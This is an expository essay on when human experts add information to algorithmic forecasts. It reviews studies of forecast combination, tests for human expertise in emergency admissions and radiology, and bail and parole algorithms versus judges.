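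People may make the same simplification in their heads. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* models correlation neglect, in which people treat an AI's recommendation as independent of their own information although both rest partly on the same evidence. A doctor who combines an algorithm's forecast with her own this way would do fine if the two forecasts were based on different evidence. If both came mostly from the same chart, she could make the forecast worse, even if she knew exactly how accurate each one was.

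Correcting a forecast for its recent errors is sometimes an easier way to improve it than finding a second forecaster. In the airline data, the combined forecast was too high in every month from May to December. Liu and Vasnev corrected each month's forecast by half of the previous month's error, which reduced the mean squared error from 150 to 103, a bigger improvement than combining the two methods had produced. They found similar benefits in American economic forecasts, though the benefits largely disappeared for forecasts a year ahead. The method needs quick feedback, which is available in a hospital but often not in a bail court.

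### Managers, photographs and brain research

In *Database Models and Managerial Intuition* (1990), the marketing researchers Robert Blattberg and Stephen Hoch combined simple statistical models with managers' judgments in five business forecasting situations. In all five, the combination was more accurate than either the model or the manager alone. Its R², the share of the variation in outcomes that the forecasts account for, was on average 0.09 higher than that of the better of the two, a 16 percent increase. That implies a rise from roughly 0.56 to 0.65, which would remove about a fifth of the remaining error.

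Human judgment added much more here than in the self-harm trial, where adding clinicians' predictions to a machine-learning model gained nothing. One likely reason is that Blattberg and Hoch used simple models, which left more for a manager to add. They also examined a "50% model + 50% manager" rule, which should do well if the two are about equally accurate or make quite different mistakes. The rule would work badly in a hospital whose algorithm is much more accurate than its doctors.

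Yes-or-no answers, or choices from a list, are harder to combine than numerical forecasts because they can't be averaged. In 2022, Mark Steyvers and colleagues studied photographs that they had distorted to make them hard to recognize. People sorted the photographs into 16 categories, such as chair, bear and bicycle, and rated their own confidence as low, medium or high. Five image-recognition programs did the same task and gave a probability for each category. Steyvers and colleagues concluded that a person and a program together can beat either alone even when one is less accurate, as long as the difference in accuracy stays within a limit. That limit depends on how closely the person's confidence is correlated with the program's, much as the limit for numerical forecasts depends on the correlation between their errors.

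Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, analyzed the same data with a simpler method. They fitted a logistic regression, which estimates the probability of each answer and gives a team member's vote more weight when that member is usually reliable and is confident in that vote. On the heavily distorted photographs, most programs were more accurate than people, but adding a person still improved every team of one or two programs. The improvement was about as large without the confidence ratings, so it may have come from averaging out mistakes.

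They then used BrainBench, which tests whether a person or model can tell the real summary of a neuroscience study from a version with altered results. GPT-4 had written the altered versions, for example by changing "decreases" to "increases". In the researchers' data, 171 neuroscience experts had each judged three cases and rated their confidence with a slider. The researchers compared these answers with those of three sizes of Llama 2, a language model from 2023. Each model's answer was the version it gave the higher probability, and the size of the difference served as its confidence. The experts never saw the models' answers.

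All three models were more accurate than the experts, yet adding an expert improved all seven teams that can be formed from one or more of the models. Without confidence ratings, adding an expert no longer helped reliably.

If a team has one expert and one more reliable model, and it ignores confidence, the model's vote outweighs the expert's every time they disagree. Taking confidence into account lets the team follow the expert when the expert is sure, as the court did with the judge in the bail example. This works only if people are right more often when they feel more certain, as these experts were. It also helped that the experts and the models found different cases difficult.

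To give people a better chance of contributing, Yáñez and colleagues left out more accurate language models and used the test cases on which the gap between people and models was smaller. Llama 2 is also far behind the models of 2026. The experiment is good evidence that experts can improve a team of somewhat better models, but it doesn't show whether they would improve a team of current ones.

### When nobody knows how good the AI is

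All of these methods need a record of past cases. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, ask what someone should do without one, for example when a scientist uses a new language model to predict the results of experiments that no one has run. They study when the AI helps the human, but their mathematics would also apply to a hospital that trusts its algorithm and has just hired an unfamiliar doctor.

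If the scientist knew exactly how the model's forecasts related to the truth and to her own, almost any new information in them would help. Without this knowledge, she wants a rule that is safe in every situation she considers possible. Byun and Wilder measure how strongly things move together by their covariance, which is the correlation multiplied by both standard deviations. Their condition for a guaranteed gain from giving the AI some positive weight is

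γ < δ × s.

Here γ is the largest covariance she considers possible between the AI's errors and her own, δ is the smallest she considers possible between the AI's forecasts and the truth, and s is the share of the variation in her own forecasts that comes from error. If the errors are unrelated or tend to go in opposite directions, the condition holds whenever the AI's forecasts track the truth at all. If the errors tend to go in the same direction, she needs to be confident that the AI's forecasts are good or accept that her own contain a lot of error.

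Byun and Wilder then measured the error correlation on two sets of forecasts. On ForecastBench, a collection of questions about future events, the errors of GPT-5 and human experts had a correlation of 0.96. Some of that correlation is unavoidable. If both give an event a 30 percent chance and it happens, both are 70 points too low, and no private knowledge would have changed that. But the figure also looks unreliable, because the experts' mean squared error was 0.51, more than twice what they would have got by answering 50 percent to every question. Telling GPT-5 to give an "unreasonable prediction" also cut its error by more than half, which would be strange if the data were correct.

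The other set, forecasts of the results of 43 social science survey experiments, is easier to interpret. The AI, GPT-5-mini, had almost three times the mean squared error of the human forecasts, but their errors had a correlation of only 0.22. Byun and Wilder first rescaled the human forecasts to fit the outcomes as well as possible. Adding the AI's forecasts then reduced the mean squared error by about 3 percent.

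Other instructions were meant to make the AI's mistakes less like people's. One was to deliberately go in the opposite direction from typical forecasters. It made GPT-5-mini's own forecasts worse than any other instruction did, but the correlation between its errors and people's fell to −0.34, and the combined forecast was the best of all, with about 6 percent less error than the human forecasts alone. This was the only one of 12 combinations of instruction and task that turned a positive correlation negative, so it would be unwise to rely on it without another test.

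Weights that work for one kind of question may also fail on another. Byun and Wilder fitted a formula for combining human and AI forecasts to all but one topic, then used it on the remaining topic. For experiments on framing, this worked about as well as a formula fitted to that topic. For experiments on attitudes to immigration, the mean squared error was six times as large. A hospital would take a similar risk if it used heart patients to decide how much weight to give a doctor's forecasts, then used the same weight for surgery.

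### As the algorithm nears perfection

Suppose the algorithm improves while the standard deviation of the doctor's errors stays at 1.5 days and the error correlation stays at 0.2. When the algorithm's errors fall to half a day, her best weight is under 5 percent and reduces the error variance by less than 2 percent. At 0.3 of a day, A / H equals the error correlation, so her weight is zero. If the errors are unrelated, her weight is A² / (A² + H²), which never reaches zero. But when the algorithm's errors fall to a tenth of a day, that weight is less than half a percent, and the hospital would need more than 200 past patients to estimate it well enough to match the algorithm alone. Yáñez and colleagues note that, in the extreme case, someone who is never wrong doesn't need a team.

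For many predictions, errors can't shrink to zero because the outcome depends partly on chance. An algorithm that correctly gives a defendant a 20 percent risk of missing court will still be off by either 20 or 80 points. If the algorithm already makes full use of everything a judge knows, she can't improve its forecast, even though its errors remain large. But a doctor may slightly improve the forecast of even a very accurate hospital algorithm by adding that a patient has nobody at home to look after him.

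## How can one tell whether a person knows something the algorithm does not?

A patient with nobody at home is a mild version of Meehl's best-known example. A formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but then someone learns that he has just broken his leg. Any sensible person would now expect him to stay at home. The formula can't make this correction because it has no variable for broken legs. Even if it had one, the past data would include too few people with broken legs to show how much the injury matters.

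In *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), Dawes, Meehl and the psychologist David Faust accepted the example but doubted that it helps clinicians much. In the few studies where clinicians saw the formula's answer and could depart from it, the clinicians would have been more accurate if they had always followed it. They saw too many exceptions, so they overrode more correct predictions than wrong ones. The three thought that clinicians who overrode the formula more sparingly might outperform it, but nobody had studied this properly.

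Suppose a formula predicts that each of 1,000 people will go to the cinema. Twenty of them have a broken leg, and 19 of those stay at home. The formula is right for 90 percent of the other 980. A friend reviews the predictions, spots 18 of the 20 broken legs, and predicts that those people will stay at home. She predicts the same for 29 of the others, or 3 percent, perhaps because they look tired, but 26 of those 29 go to the cinema. Her changes correct about 20 predictions and spoil about 27.

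In general, overriding raises the fraction correct only if

b × s × (2q − 1) > (1 − b) × f × (2p − 1).

Here b is the share of cases that are real exceptions, s is the share of those exceptions that the person spots, and q is the chance that the formula is wrong about one she spots. On the other side, f is the share of ordinary cases that she mistakes for exceptions, and p is the chance that the formula is right about one of those cases. The friend would help only if she kept f below about 2 percent. If 200 of the 1,000 people had broken legs, f could be as high as 25 percent.

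To justify an override, the exception must also be strongly tied to the outcome. A sprained ankle might raise the chance of staying at home from 10 to 40 percent. That should lower the predicted chance of going out, but going out is still more likely. Someone who spots every sprained ankle and reverses the forecast each time will therefore make predictions less accurate, even though she knows something useful. Counting good and bad overrides doesn't show whether a person has information, because the count also depends on how well she uses it.

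### Swapping predictions between look-alikes

*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) presents a test for whether an expert picks up on something that the records leave out. She can pass it even if she predicts less accurately than the algorithm.

The test starts from the assumption that the person has nothing to add. In that case, once we know the recorded facts, her prediction tells us nothing more about the outcome. If two cases have identical recorded facts and she makes different predictions about them, it is an accident which case got which prediction. The procedure checks whether her predictions look like such accidents:

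1. Pair the cases that are most alike in the facts available to the algorithm, using each case only once.
2. Flip a coin for each pair. On heads, swap the person's two predictions, but leave the facts and outcomes where they are.
3. Count the errors in the shuffled data.
4. Repeat the coin flips many times.
5. Find the share of shuffled versions that have fewer errors than the real one, settling ties by another coin flip, so that on average half of them count.

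This share is the p-value, roughly the chance that a person with nothing to add would do this well by luck.

Suppose a court releases everyone for a while and asks the Kentucky judge only to write down who will miss court. It then finds eight pairs of defendants with identical answers on the points table:

| Number of pairs | Judge's predictions | What happened | Effect of a swap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
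| 5 | One will miss court, one will appear | She was right about both | Two more errors |
| 2 | The same for both | One missed court, one appeared | None |
| 1 | One will miss court, one will appear | Both appeared | None |

Only the first five pairs matter. The coin flips for these pairs have 32 equally likely outcomes. None beats the judge's real record, and the one that leaves all five pairs unchanged ties it. Counting the tie as half gives a p-value of 1/64, or about 0.016, so she probably knows something that isn't in the table. If she had got one of the five pairs backwards, one outcome would beat her record and five would tie it, giving a p-value of 3.5/32, or about 0.11, which is weak evidence.

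The court doesn't need to understand how the judge thinks. It also doesn't need to choose an algorithm for comparison, because any algorithm that uses only the twelve answers gives both defendants in a pair the same forecast. The judge can be too pessimistic about defendants in general and still pass, because swapping doesn't change how many people she expects to miss court.

The test is less reliable when the pairs don't match exactly. If a doctor admits the patient with the slightly faster pulse, she may be using the recorded pulse, and a researcher could mistake this for private information. Alur and colleagues calculate how much such mismatches can raise the false positive rate. Using more pairs makes the test more sensitive but requires accepting worse matches. With dozens of measurements per patient, there may be hardly any good matches.

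### Bleeding patients in the emergency room

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to three American hospitals with acute bleeding in the digestive tract. Emergency doctors had to decide whether to admit each one. A standard risk tool, the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, combines nine facts, including blood pressure, pulse and hemoglobin, into a number from 0 to 23. Guidelines say that patients who score 0 or 1 can safely go home.

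The researchers counted an admission as correct if the patient needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days. They counted a discharge as wrong if the patient died or had to return to hospital within 30 days. About 42 percent of patients had one of these bad outcomes.

| Who gets admitted | Share admitted | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Fraction correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
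| Doctors' own choice | 86% | 99% | 76% | 55% |
| Score above 0 | 88% | 99% | 81% | 53% |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 98% | 67% | 60% |
| Score above 2 | 73% | 97% | 57% | 66% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 73% | 16% | 79% |

A simple cutoff at 7 classifies a much larger fraction of patients correctly than the doctors did. But that cutoff would send home more than a quarter of the patients who had a bad outcome, which the doctors were clearly trying to avoid. When the cutoff is set to match the doctors' 99 percent hit rate, the score has a slightly higher false-alarm rate than they did.

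The researchers then formed 1,000 pairs of patients with identical values on all nine inputs. In 956 pairs, a swap made no difference to the number of errors. In 42 of the other 44, the doctors had admitted the patient with the bad outcome and sent the other one home. None of the 1,000 shuffled versions did better. (With only 100 pairs, the doctors were right in five and wrong in one, for a p-value of 0.06.)

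This is strong evidence that the doctors' decisions contain information that the nine inputs lack. For example, the doctors might know whether the patient takes blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely. The score doesn't include blood thinners, and the hospital's records may not list them, but a doctor can ask the patient.

The test can also come out positive for less interesting reasons. The score sorts measurements such as hemoglobin into bands, so two patients with identical inputs may have different readings on the doctor's screen, though Alur and colleagues found similar results with other definitions of the inputs. One of the three hospitals may also get sicker patients and admit people more freely. The test could then come out positive even if no doctor could tell apart two patients with identical inputs.

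Admission may also affect the outcome, since a patient who goes home can't have an urgent procedure that evening. The researchers think this problem is much reduced because a different specialist decides on the procedure and because they could see which patients came back. Their test still assumes that the prediction doesn't change the outcome, which is never quite true in a hospital.

### Finding the cases where the person helps

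A positive test doesn't show for which patients a doctor's opinion is useful. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) ran into this problem with the same data in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*. When they grouped 2,893 of the patients by the nine inputs, they got 669 groups, most with only a handful of people. Grouping by the total score gave larger groups, and within most of them the doctors' decisions still predicted the outcome. But the doctors may have been responding to differences in the nine inputs that a better algorithm could also have found.

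The researchers first choose a set of models that the hospital could realistically use. A program then makes a forecast for each patient and keeps correcting it wherever some model in the set could still improve it. Patients who end up with about the same forecast form a group. Within each group, no model in the set can predict the outcome appreciably better than a single forecast for everyone, so the researchers check whether the doctors' decisions predict it.

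Suppose 40 percent of the patients in one group have a bad outcome. A forecast of 40 percent for everyone has a Brier score of 0.24. The doctors admit 80 percent of the group, and 48 percent of those they admit have a bad outcome, compared with 8 percent of those they send home. Forecasting 48 percent for the admitted patients and 8 percent for those sent home lowers the score to 0.214.

Alur and colleagues prove that the human's predictions lower the mean squared error in a group by at least

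4 × Cov² − 2α

compared with any model in the set. Cov is the covariance between the human's predictions and the outcomes in that group, and α is the largest covariance that any of the models still has with the outcomes there. In the example, Cov is 0.064, so if α is zero the guaranteed reduction is 0.016. (The actual one is 0.026.) If the doctors' decisions are unrelated to the outcome in some group, the method ignores them there.

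For the bleeding patients, the set consisted of all decision trees with at most three questions in a row, which produced seven groups. In 724 patients whom the researchers had set aside, the doctors' decisions still carried information within groups. Adding those decisions to the forecast lowered the mean squared error only from 0.144 to 0.136, a difference that was not statistically significant. The doctors probably know something the algorithm does not, but with this many patients it is hard to tell whether their knowledge improves the average forecast.

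A hospital can also use the groups to decide where to rely on its doctors' judgment. In one policy the researchers describe, doctors decide for only one of the seven groups, and a fixed rule decides for the other 86 percent of patients. The false-alarm rate falls from 77 to 54 percent, but the hit rate is 97.4 percent, below the 99 percent expected under guidelines. The researchers compared 2,187 policies, including this one, on the same 724 patients, so it would probably do somewhat worse on new patients.

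### Radiologists and eight models

Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, used the method on 500 chest X-rays. Eight leading models from a public competition and three radiologists checked for atelectasis, a partial or complete collapse of the lung. The radiologists and the models performed about equally well overall. All eight models predicted atelectasis on 148 of the X-rays (29.6 percent). The radiologists disagreed with the models on some of these, and their answers were informative about whether atelectasis was present.

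The published percentages imply that 106 of the 148 patients had atelectasis. The first radiologist recognized 18 of the 42 patients without it but missed 17 of the 106 with it, so she was right about 107 patients, while the models were right about 106. The third radiologist was also right about 107, and the second about only 97. When the first radiologist said no, the chance of atelectasis fell from 72 to 49 percent. That is a large change, but atelectasis was still about as likely as not, much like the sprained ankle.

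The radiologists saw only the images, so they had no private information. They must have noticed patterns that the models missed, and a better model might find them. The eight models had trained on the same collection of X-rays, which may explain why they made the same mistakes. The correct answers came from a majority vote of five other radiologists, so some of the three radiologists' advantage may come from people with the same training reading ambiguous images the same way.

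Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, measure only the information that would change what the hospital does. For each case, they compare the expected utility of the best action after hearing the radiologist with that of following the model's choice. The average difference is the value of asking the radiologist. They calculated it for all 25 combinations of five radiologists and five lung and heart conditions. When both kinds of error were treated as equally bad, the radiologist's opinion had some value in all 25. When a false alarm was treated as five times as bad as a missed case, it had none in 18 of them, although the radiologists knew just as much.

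This measure can also help a hospital decide which X-rays its radiologists should review. When costs were equal and radiologists had time to review only a tenth of the X-rays, choosing the cases with the highest estimated value brought almost twice the benefit of choosing those where the radiologist was likely to add the most information.

### Giving the information to the model

These results all depend on which facts the algorithm has. If blood thinners explain the doctors' success, the hospital could ask about them on the admission form. Researchers could then pair patients who also match on blood thinners, and that part of the doctors' advantage would disappear. A positive test is therefore as much a reason to look for missing inputs as to keep asking doctors for predictions.

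In another experiment that Alur and colleagues analyzed, people looked at photographs of groups who had tried to solve an escape-room puzzle and guessed whether they had succeeded. The algorithms received 33 features of each photograph, such as the number of people and their ages. The best model was right 72 percent of the time, and the best group of human guessers 67 percent. Still, the human guesses helped to predict success among photographs that the model couldn't distinguish. Because the people had seen the whole photograph, a model that processes the image itself might detect much of what they noticed.

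Alur and colleagues prove that their guarantee also holds for free text, such as doctors' notes. If a second model can turn the notes into well-calibrated forecasts, those forecasts can improve on any model in the original set. The paper includes no experiment with real notes, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

Language models also make Meehl's broken leg easier for an algorithm to handle. A regression needs data on past moviegoers with broken legs before it can give the injury a weight. A language model can use the sentence "he broke his leg this morning" without such data, because its training text already connects broken legs with staying at home. Someone still has to find out about the leg and write it down. In the bail case, a clerk could type in that the defendant's sister has moved away. The judge's unease about the defendant's glances at the door is harder to record, and it is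 also the information most likely to be noise.

Some recent work tries to get such knowledge out of people. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making* (Guo and Spiess, 2026) reports that Guo and colleagues (2025) value an extra signal by how much it raises the best payoff anyone could achieve. In a 2026 follow-up, researchers fine-tuned a language model to extract from a supervisor's context signals that complement an existing recommendation.

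Guo and Spiess instead propose an algorithm that picks out a few important facts about each case and leaves the person to combine them with whatever else she knows. They simulated this with data on about 1,500 homes around Minneapolis. Choosing up to ten facts separately for each home cut the losses from bad decisions by more than half, compared with always showing the same facts. But the simulated decision-makers had no private information, so the simulation doesn't show how much real people would add.

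Sometimes people can't explain what they know, but their past choices reveal some of it. In *The Value of Human Expertise*, Sturt (2026) considers a company that wants to improve what a local shop sells. Suppose the manager has always stocked product C, which earns $18 per customer. Product A would earn $40 if every customer wanted it and nothing if none did, and product B would appeal to exactly the customers who don't want A. The company has no data on A or B, so C looks like the only safe choice.

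But the manager talks to customers every day, and the company thinks her choice is at most 10 percent below the best possible one. If that is right, no product can earn more than $20. Customers must then be evenly split between A and B, or one of the two would earn more. So the company can switch to A and earn $20, without the manager saying what she knows about them. If the company has overrated her, A might earn nothing. Sturt therefore suggests showing the company what each option is guaranteed to earn at every level of trust in the manager.

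## Do judges add information or noise when they overrule a bail algorithm?

A court can't find out what a jailed defendant would have done if released, so it is hard to say whether the judge or an algorithm predicts better.

At a bail hearing, an American judge decides what happens to a defendant between arrest and trial. She may release him on his promise to return, add conditions such as regular check-ins, require a deposit, or keep him in jail. Many defendants can't pay a high deposit, so researchers often treat the choice as release or jail.

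Suppose a judge hears 100 cases and releases 80 defendants. An algorithm that also has to release 80 would choose partly different people:

| Judge's decision | Algorithm's choice | Defendants | Missed court |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Release | Release | 70 | 8 |
| Release | Jail | 10 | 4 |
| Jail | Release | 10 | Unknown |
| Jail | Jail | 10 | Unknown |

Of the 80 defendants the judge released, 12 missed court, or 15 percent. The algorithm would have released ten people she jailed, and its rate depends on how many of them would have appeared in court. If all ten would have, its rate is 8 in 80, or 10 percent. If none would have, its rate is 18 in 80, or 22.5 percent. Because of this problem, known as selective labels, we can't tell whether the algorithm is much better than the judge or much worse.

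Using released defendants with similar records to fill the gap assumes that the judge had no good reason to jail these ten and release the others, which is the point in dispute. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, points out that the data come from the decision process researchers hope to improve.

### Strict and lenient judges in New York

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) partly gets around the problem. It uses records of about 758,000 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013, roughly three quarters of whom judges had released. Which judge a defendant got depended largely on who was on duty, so strict and lenient judges in the same courthouse saw similar defendants.

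Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 out of 100 defendants and a strict one releases 80. The researchers start with the lenient judge's 90 and let the algorithm jail the ten it considers riskiest. The lenient judge released the remaining 80, so the researchers know which of them missed court. If fewer did than among the strict judge's 80, the algorithm chose whom to jail better than the strict judge did. The algorithm also chose better than the stricter judges when the researchers made this comparison in New York.

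Kleinberg and colleagues then simulated what would happen if the algorithm decided every case. With the same number of people in jail, crime would fall by up to 24.7 percent. Alternatively, the city could jail up to 41.9 percent fewer people without any increase in crime. "Crime" here mainly means missing court, the one risk that New York law told judges to consider. These figures are less certain than the comparison of strict and lenient judges, because the researchers had to use the behavior of released defendants with similar records to estimate what jailed defendants would have done. Still, the judges made mistakes even in clear cases, releasing almost half of the 1 percent of defendants whom the algorithm rated riskiest.

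The researchers also built a model of the judges, much as Goldberg had done with clinicians, that used the case file to predict how likely judges were to release each defendant. Releasing the defendants with the highest predicted chance of release would have led to less crime than the judges' actual decisions did. Goldberg's clinicians had seen only the test profiles that their models used, but the New York judges had also seen the defendants and heard from lawyers, so they could have used information the model lacked. On average, their departures from their usual practice did more harm than good.

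Kleinberg and colleagues warn that judges may care about more than the outcome the algorithm predicts. A judge who worries more about violence than about missed hearings, or who might go easy on a defendant because he is young, would look like a poor predictor when she was pursuing a different aim. In the simulations, the algorithm could reduce every category of crime and racial disparities, but no one can check every aim a judge might have.

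The economist Ashesh Rambachan instead looked for judges whose decisions would be hard to explain if they were predicting accurately, however they weighed the two kinds of error. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite his estimate that at least 20 percent of judges make systematic prediction mistakes, and the true share could be much higher.

### Judges who have seen the score

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers a large mid-Atlantic city where judges, unlike those in New York, saw an algorithm's advice. The data include 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's tool adds up points to give each defendant one score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court and another for the risk of a new arrest. It recommends jail for anyone who scores 6 for a new arrest, about 16 percent of cases.

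The judges jailed 12 percent of the people whom the tool recommended releasing, and released 54 percent of those it recommended jailing. Some of these overrides did not come from disagreement about who was risky. A judge who thinks the city jails too many people will release some defendants who score a 6. More of her defendants will get into trouble, even if she ranks their risk exactly as the tool does.

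Angelova and colleagues therefore compare each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge releases 90 percent of defendants, they compare her with an algorithm that releases the 90 percent with the lowest predicted risk. The measure is the misconduct rate, the share of released defendants who missed court or were arrested again. A judge who differs from the algorithm only in leniency will have the same misconduct rate, so she can do better only by choosing more accurately whom to release.

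To calculate the algorithm's misconduct rate, the researchers need to know what share of all defendants below a given score cutoff would commit misconduct if released, including those whom judges jailed. Judges who work similar shifts get similar defendants, so this share should be about the same for each judge. Suppose one judge releases 80 percent of the defendants below the cutoff, and 12 percent of those released commit misconduct. Another releases 90 percent, and 13 percent of those released commit misconduct. A straight line through these two points reaches 14 percent at a release rate of 100 percent, which is the estimate for the whole group. The researchers draw such a line through the figures for all 62 judges and repeat the procedure at many cutoffs.

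Without this step, Angelova and colleagues could have concluded only that between 0 and 98 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm.

Angelova and colleagues find that the judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points on average, or about 300 additional incidents a year. After allowing for luck, they estimate that 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10 percent did better. The 90 percent figure was unchanged in the version published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025.

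They also estimate that 69 percent of judges would have done better by releasing the same number of people at random. This result is less certain because it depends on an estimate that 14.7 percent of defendants would have got into trouble if judges had released everyone. The rate was 15.9 percent among the 83 percent of defendants whom judges did release, which implies a rate of only about 9 percent among those they jailed. That would be odd, because judges jailed high-scoring defendants almost four times as often as the rest. The 14.7 percent estimate has a standard error of one point, and an error of that size would change the 9 percent figure by about six points. The comparison with the algorithm requires less guesswork, since judges released 88 percent of the people the tool recommended releasing.

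The main result still depends on extending the line correctly. In one check, the researchers extended it only as far as the most lenient judge and considered the best and worst cases for everyone else. At least 87 percent of judges still did worse than the algorithm. The result also assumes that judges aim only to prevent misconduct. The law in this city allows no other aim, though judges may not always obey it. When Angelova and colleagues weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91 percent of judges did worse. The share never fell below 74 percent when they looked separately at groups defined by race, age, education and seriousness of the charge.

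Fewer judges can beat a better algorithm. The researchers tested the kind of machine-learning model used in the New York study on the same facts the city's tool uses. It lowered misconduct by another 0.4 points on average, and the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm rose to 95 percent.

However, these judges had little chance to learn anything from the defendant. They generally decided before the hearing, which usually took less than five minutes, with the defendant on a video link from jail. Most of what they knew beyond the score came from a written report, which gave details of the charges, the defendant's address, and any concerns the pretrial services officer had. A judge who asks a defendant how he plans to get to court might do better.

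The judges saw the tool's recommendation before they decided, so the study measures their overrides rather than their independent judgment. Judges whose overrides do harm might still know something useful, like the friend who noticed most of the broken legs.

### What the better judges do differently

Angelova and colleagues could not reliably tell whether any particular judge beat the algorithm. To look for differences, they split the judges into two groups: those with at least a 90 percent chance of being worse than the algorithm, and everyone else. The weaker group raised misconduct by 3.5 points on average, and the stronger group lowered it by 1.5.

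The two groups overruled the tool about equally often and at the same scores. They also gave similar weight to the facts the tool uses. When the researchers modeled each group's decisions from those facts, the two models performed almost identically, and slightly worse than the tool. But the stronger judges did better than the model of their decisions, while the weaker judges did worse than theirs. This suggests that some New York judges could have helped by departing from their usual practice, even though such departures did harm on average.

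The weaker judges were much less willing than the stronger ones to release people who had an out-of-state address or no telephone number, although neither fact predicted misconduct particularly well. They were more willing to release people when the pretrial officer had noted a concern, such as a threat to a victim, even though such concerns did predict misconduct. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the weaker ones said they gave more weight to race, while the stronger ones said they gave more weight to mental health, drug problems and whether the defendant could afford bail.

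The weaker judges also reacted to other people's cases. After seeing a defendant who had been arrested for a homicide or another very serious violent crime while out on bail, they released fewer people. Their release rate fell by 5.6 points over the next four shifts, while the stronger judges' rate barely moved. Usually a different judge had released that defendant, and his case gave almost no information about the next one. The chart in NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a summary from the American economics institute that issued the study, shows a drop of about 12 points for the weaker judges by the second shift. Across all judges, the extra detentions mostly affected people with low scores, and misconduct among those released did not detectably fall. This is noise in the strict sense, because the same defendant could be released or jailed depending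 on which day he appeared in court.

The stronger judges also set different release conditions, which makes their success harder to interpret. They were 13 points more likely than the weaker judges to order supervision before trial and 9 points more likely to set drug or alcohol conditions, while the weaker judges relied more on money bail. If supervision and treatment prevent some misconduct, part of the stronger judges' advantage comes from these conditions rather than from better predictions. A city could then get some of the same benefit by attaching such conditions to the tool's recommendations.

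### A randomized trial in Wisconsin

The trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, seems to support the opposite conclusion. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes it as the first real-world randomized trial of giving judges algorithmic risk scores. In a randomly chosen half of the cases, the judge received the defendant's scores on the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) and its recommendation of either cash bail or a signature bond. Ben-Michael and colleagues analyzed interim data on 1,891 first-arrest cases.

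Randomization avoids part of the selective-labels problem. The researchers could not see how people given cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. But random assignment meant that each half of the cases had about the same number of people who would have behaved well. If the judge gave signature bonds to 20 more of these people when the scores were available, about 20 fewer must have received unnecessary cash bail. So the researchers could calculate the change in errors without knowing the total number of errors.

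Seeing the PSA's recommendation made little difference. The judge disagreed with it in 30 percent of cases when it was hidden and 25 percent when it was shown, but set cash bail about a quarter of the time either way. The error rate did not measurably change. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from their wider review that such tools had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions. But Albright found in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* that lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30 to 40 percent in borderline cases, possibly because they make leniency less risky for the judge.

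No group in the trial had the PSA decide alone, so its performance has to come from the cases where it disagreed with the judge. In the half without scores, there were 284 such cases:

| Judge's decision | PSA recommendation | Cases | Behavior on a signature bond |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Signature bond | Cash bail | 195 | Known |
| Cash bail | Signature bond | 89 | Unknown |

Even if the PSA was right about all 89 people in the second row, it would have made no more errors than the judge overall only if at least 53 of the 195 people in the first row, or 27 percent, got into trouble. In the whole sample, only 5 percent of defendants were arrested for a new violent crime, so the PSA's recommendations almost certainly produced more errors than the judge if violence is the concern. The answer is less clear for missed court dates and new arrests of any kind, because their rates in the whole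 sample, 18 and 25 percent, are closer to 27 percent.

Whether the judge or the PSA decides better also depends on how bad each kind of error is. For violent crime, Ben-Michael and colleagues prefer the judge if imposing unnecessary cash bail is at least 0.35 times as bad as giving a signature bond to someone who then commits such a crime. For missed court dates, the threshold is 1.63. Below these thresholds, the data don't clearly show which is better. The researchers tried ratios from 0.01 to 100 and found none at which the PSA was clearly better.

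They also gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, a language model from 2024, and asked it to decide as a Dane County judge. Llama 3 was also harsher than the real judge and would have imposed much more unnecessary cash bail.

The algorithm beat most judges in the mid-Atlantic city but did worse than the judge here, probably in large part because it was stricter. The PSA recommended cash bail in 36 percent of the cases that the judge decided without it, and the judge imposed cash bail in 25 percent. A stricter rule will produce more false alarms even if it ranks defendants better. Angelova and colleagues removed this difference by comparing at equal release rates, but Ben-Michael and colleagues kept it because they were testing the recommendations as Dane County would use them. Their result is good evidence against the county's policy for turning scores into recommendations, but it doesn't show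 that the judge was better at telling which defendants were riskier. A policy that recommended cash bail for only the riskiest 25 percent might have done as well as the judge or better.

The places and decisions also differ. Cash bail in Dane County is not the same as jail, since some defendants pay it and go home. The county's judges may be better than most, or its tool may be worse. The interim data cover only about 40 percent of the cases in the trial, so the final results could differ. But the trial's comparison of the judge with and without the score is more trustworthy than anything in the other two studies, because it doesn't rely on a line fitted to judges' release rates.

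### Overrides in parole supervision

Officials also overrule risk scores after people leave prison. Assamidanov and Powell (2023), in *Striking a Balance*, studied Georgia, where a score from 1 to 10 determines whether the state recommends standard, high or specialized supervision for a parolee. They focused on 8,352 parolees whose scores were near the cutoffs. Parole officers chose stricter supervision than recommended for 1,254 and lighter for 941.

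Within three years, 55 percent of the people under stricter supervision were arrested again, compared with 62 percent of those whose officers followed the score. The people under stricter supervision were also about a year older and had fewer past arrests for drug and property crimes, but more convictions for violence. To account for these differences, Assamidanov and Powell rely on parolees being assigned to officers at random. They conclude that stricter overrides reduced new arrests and that lighter ones had no significant effect.

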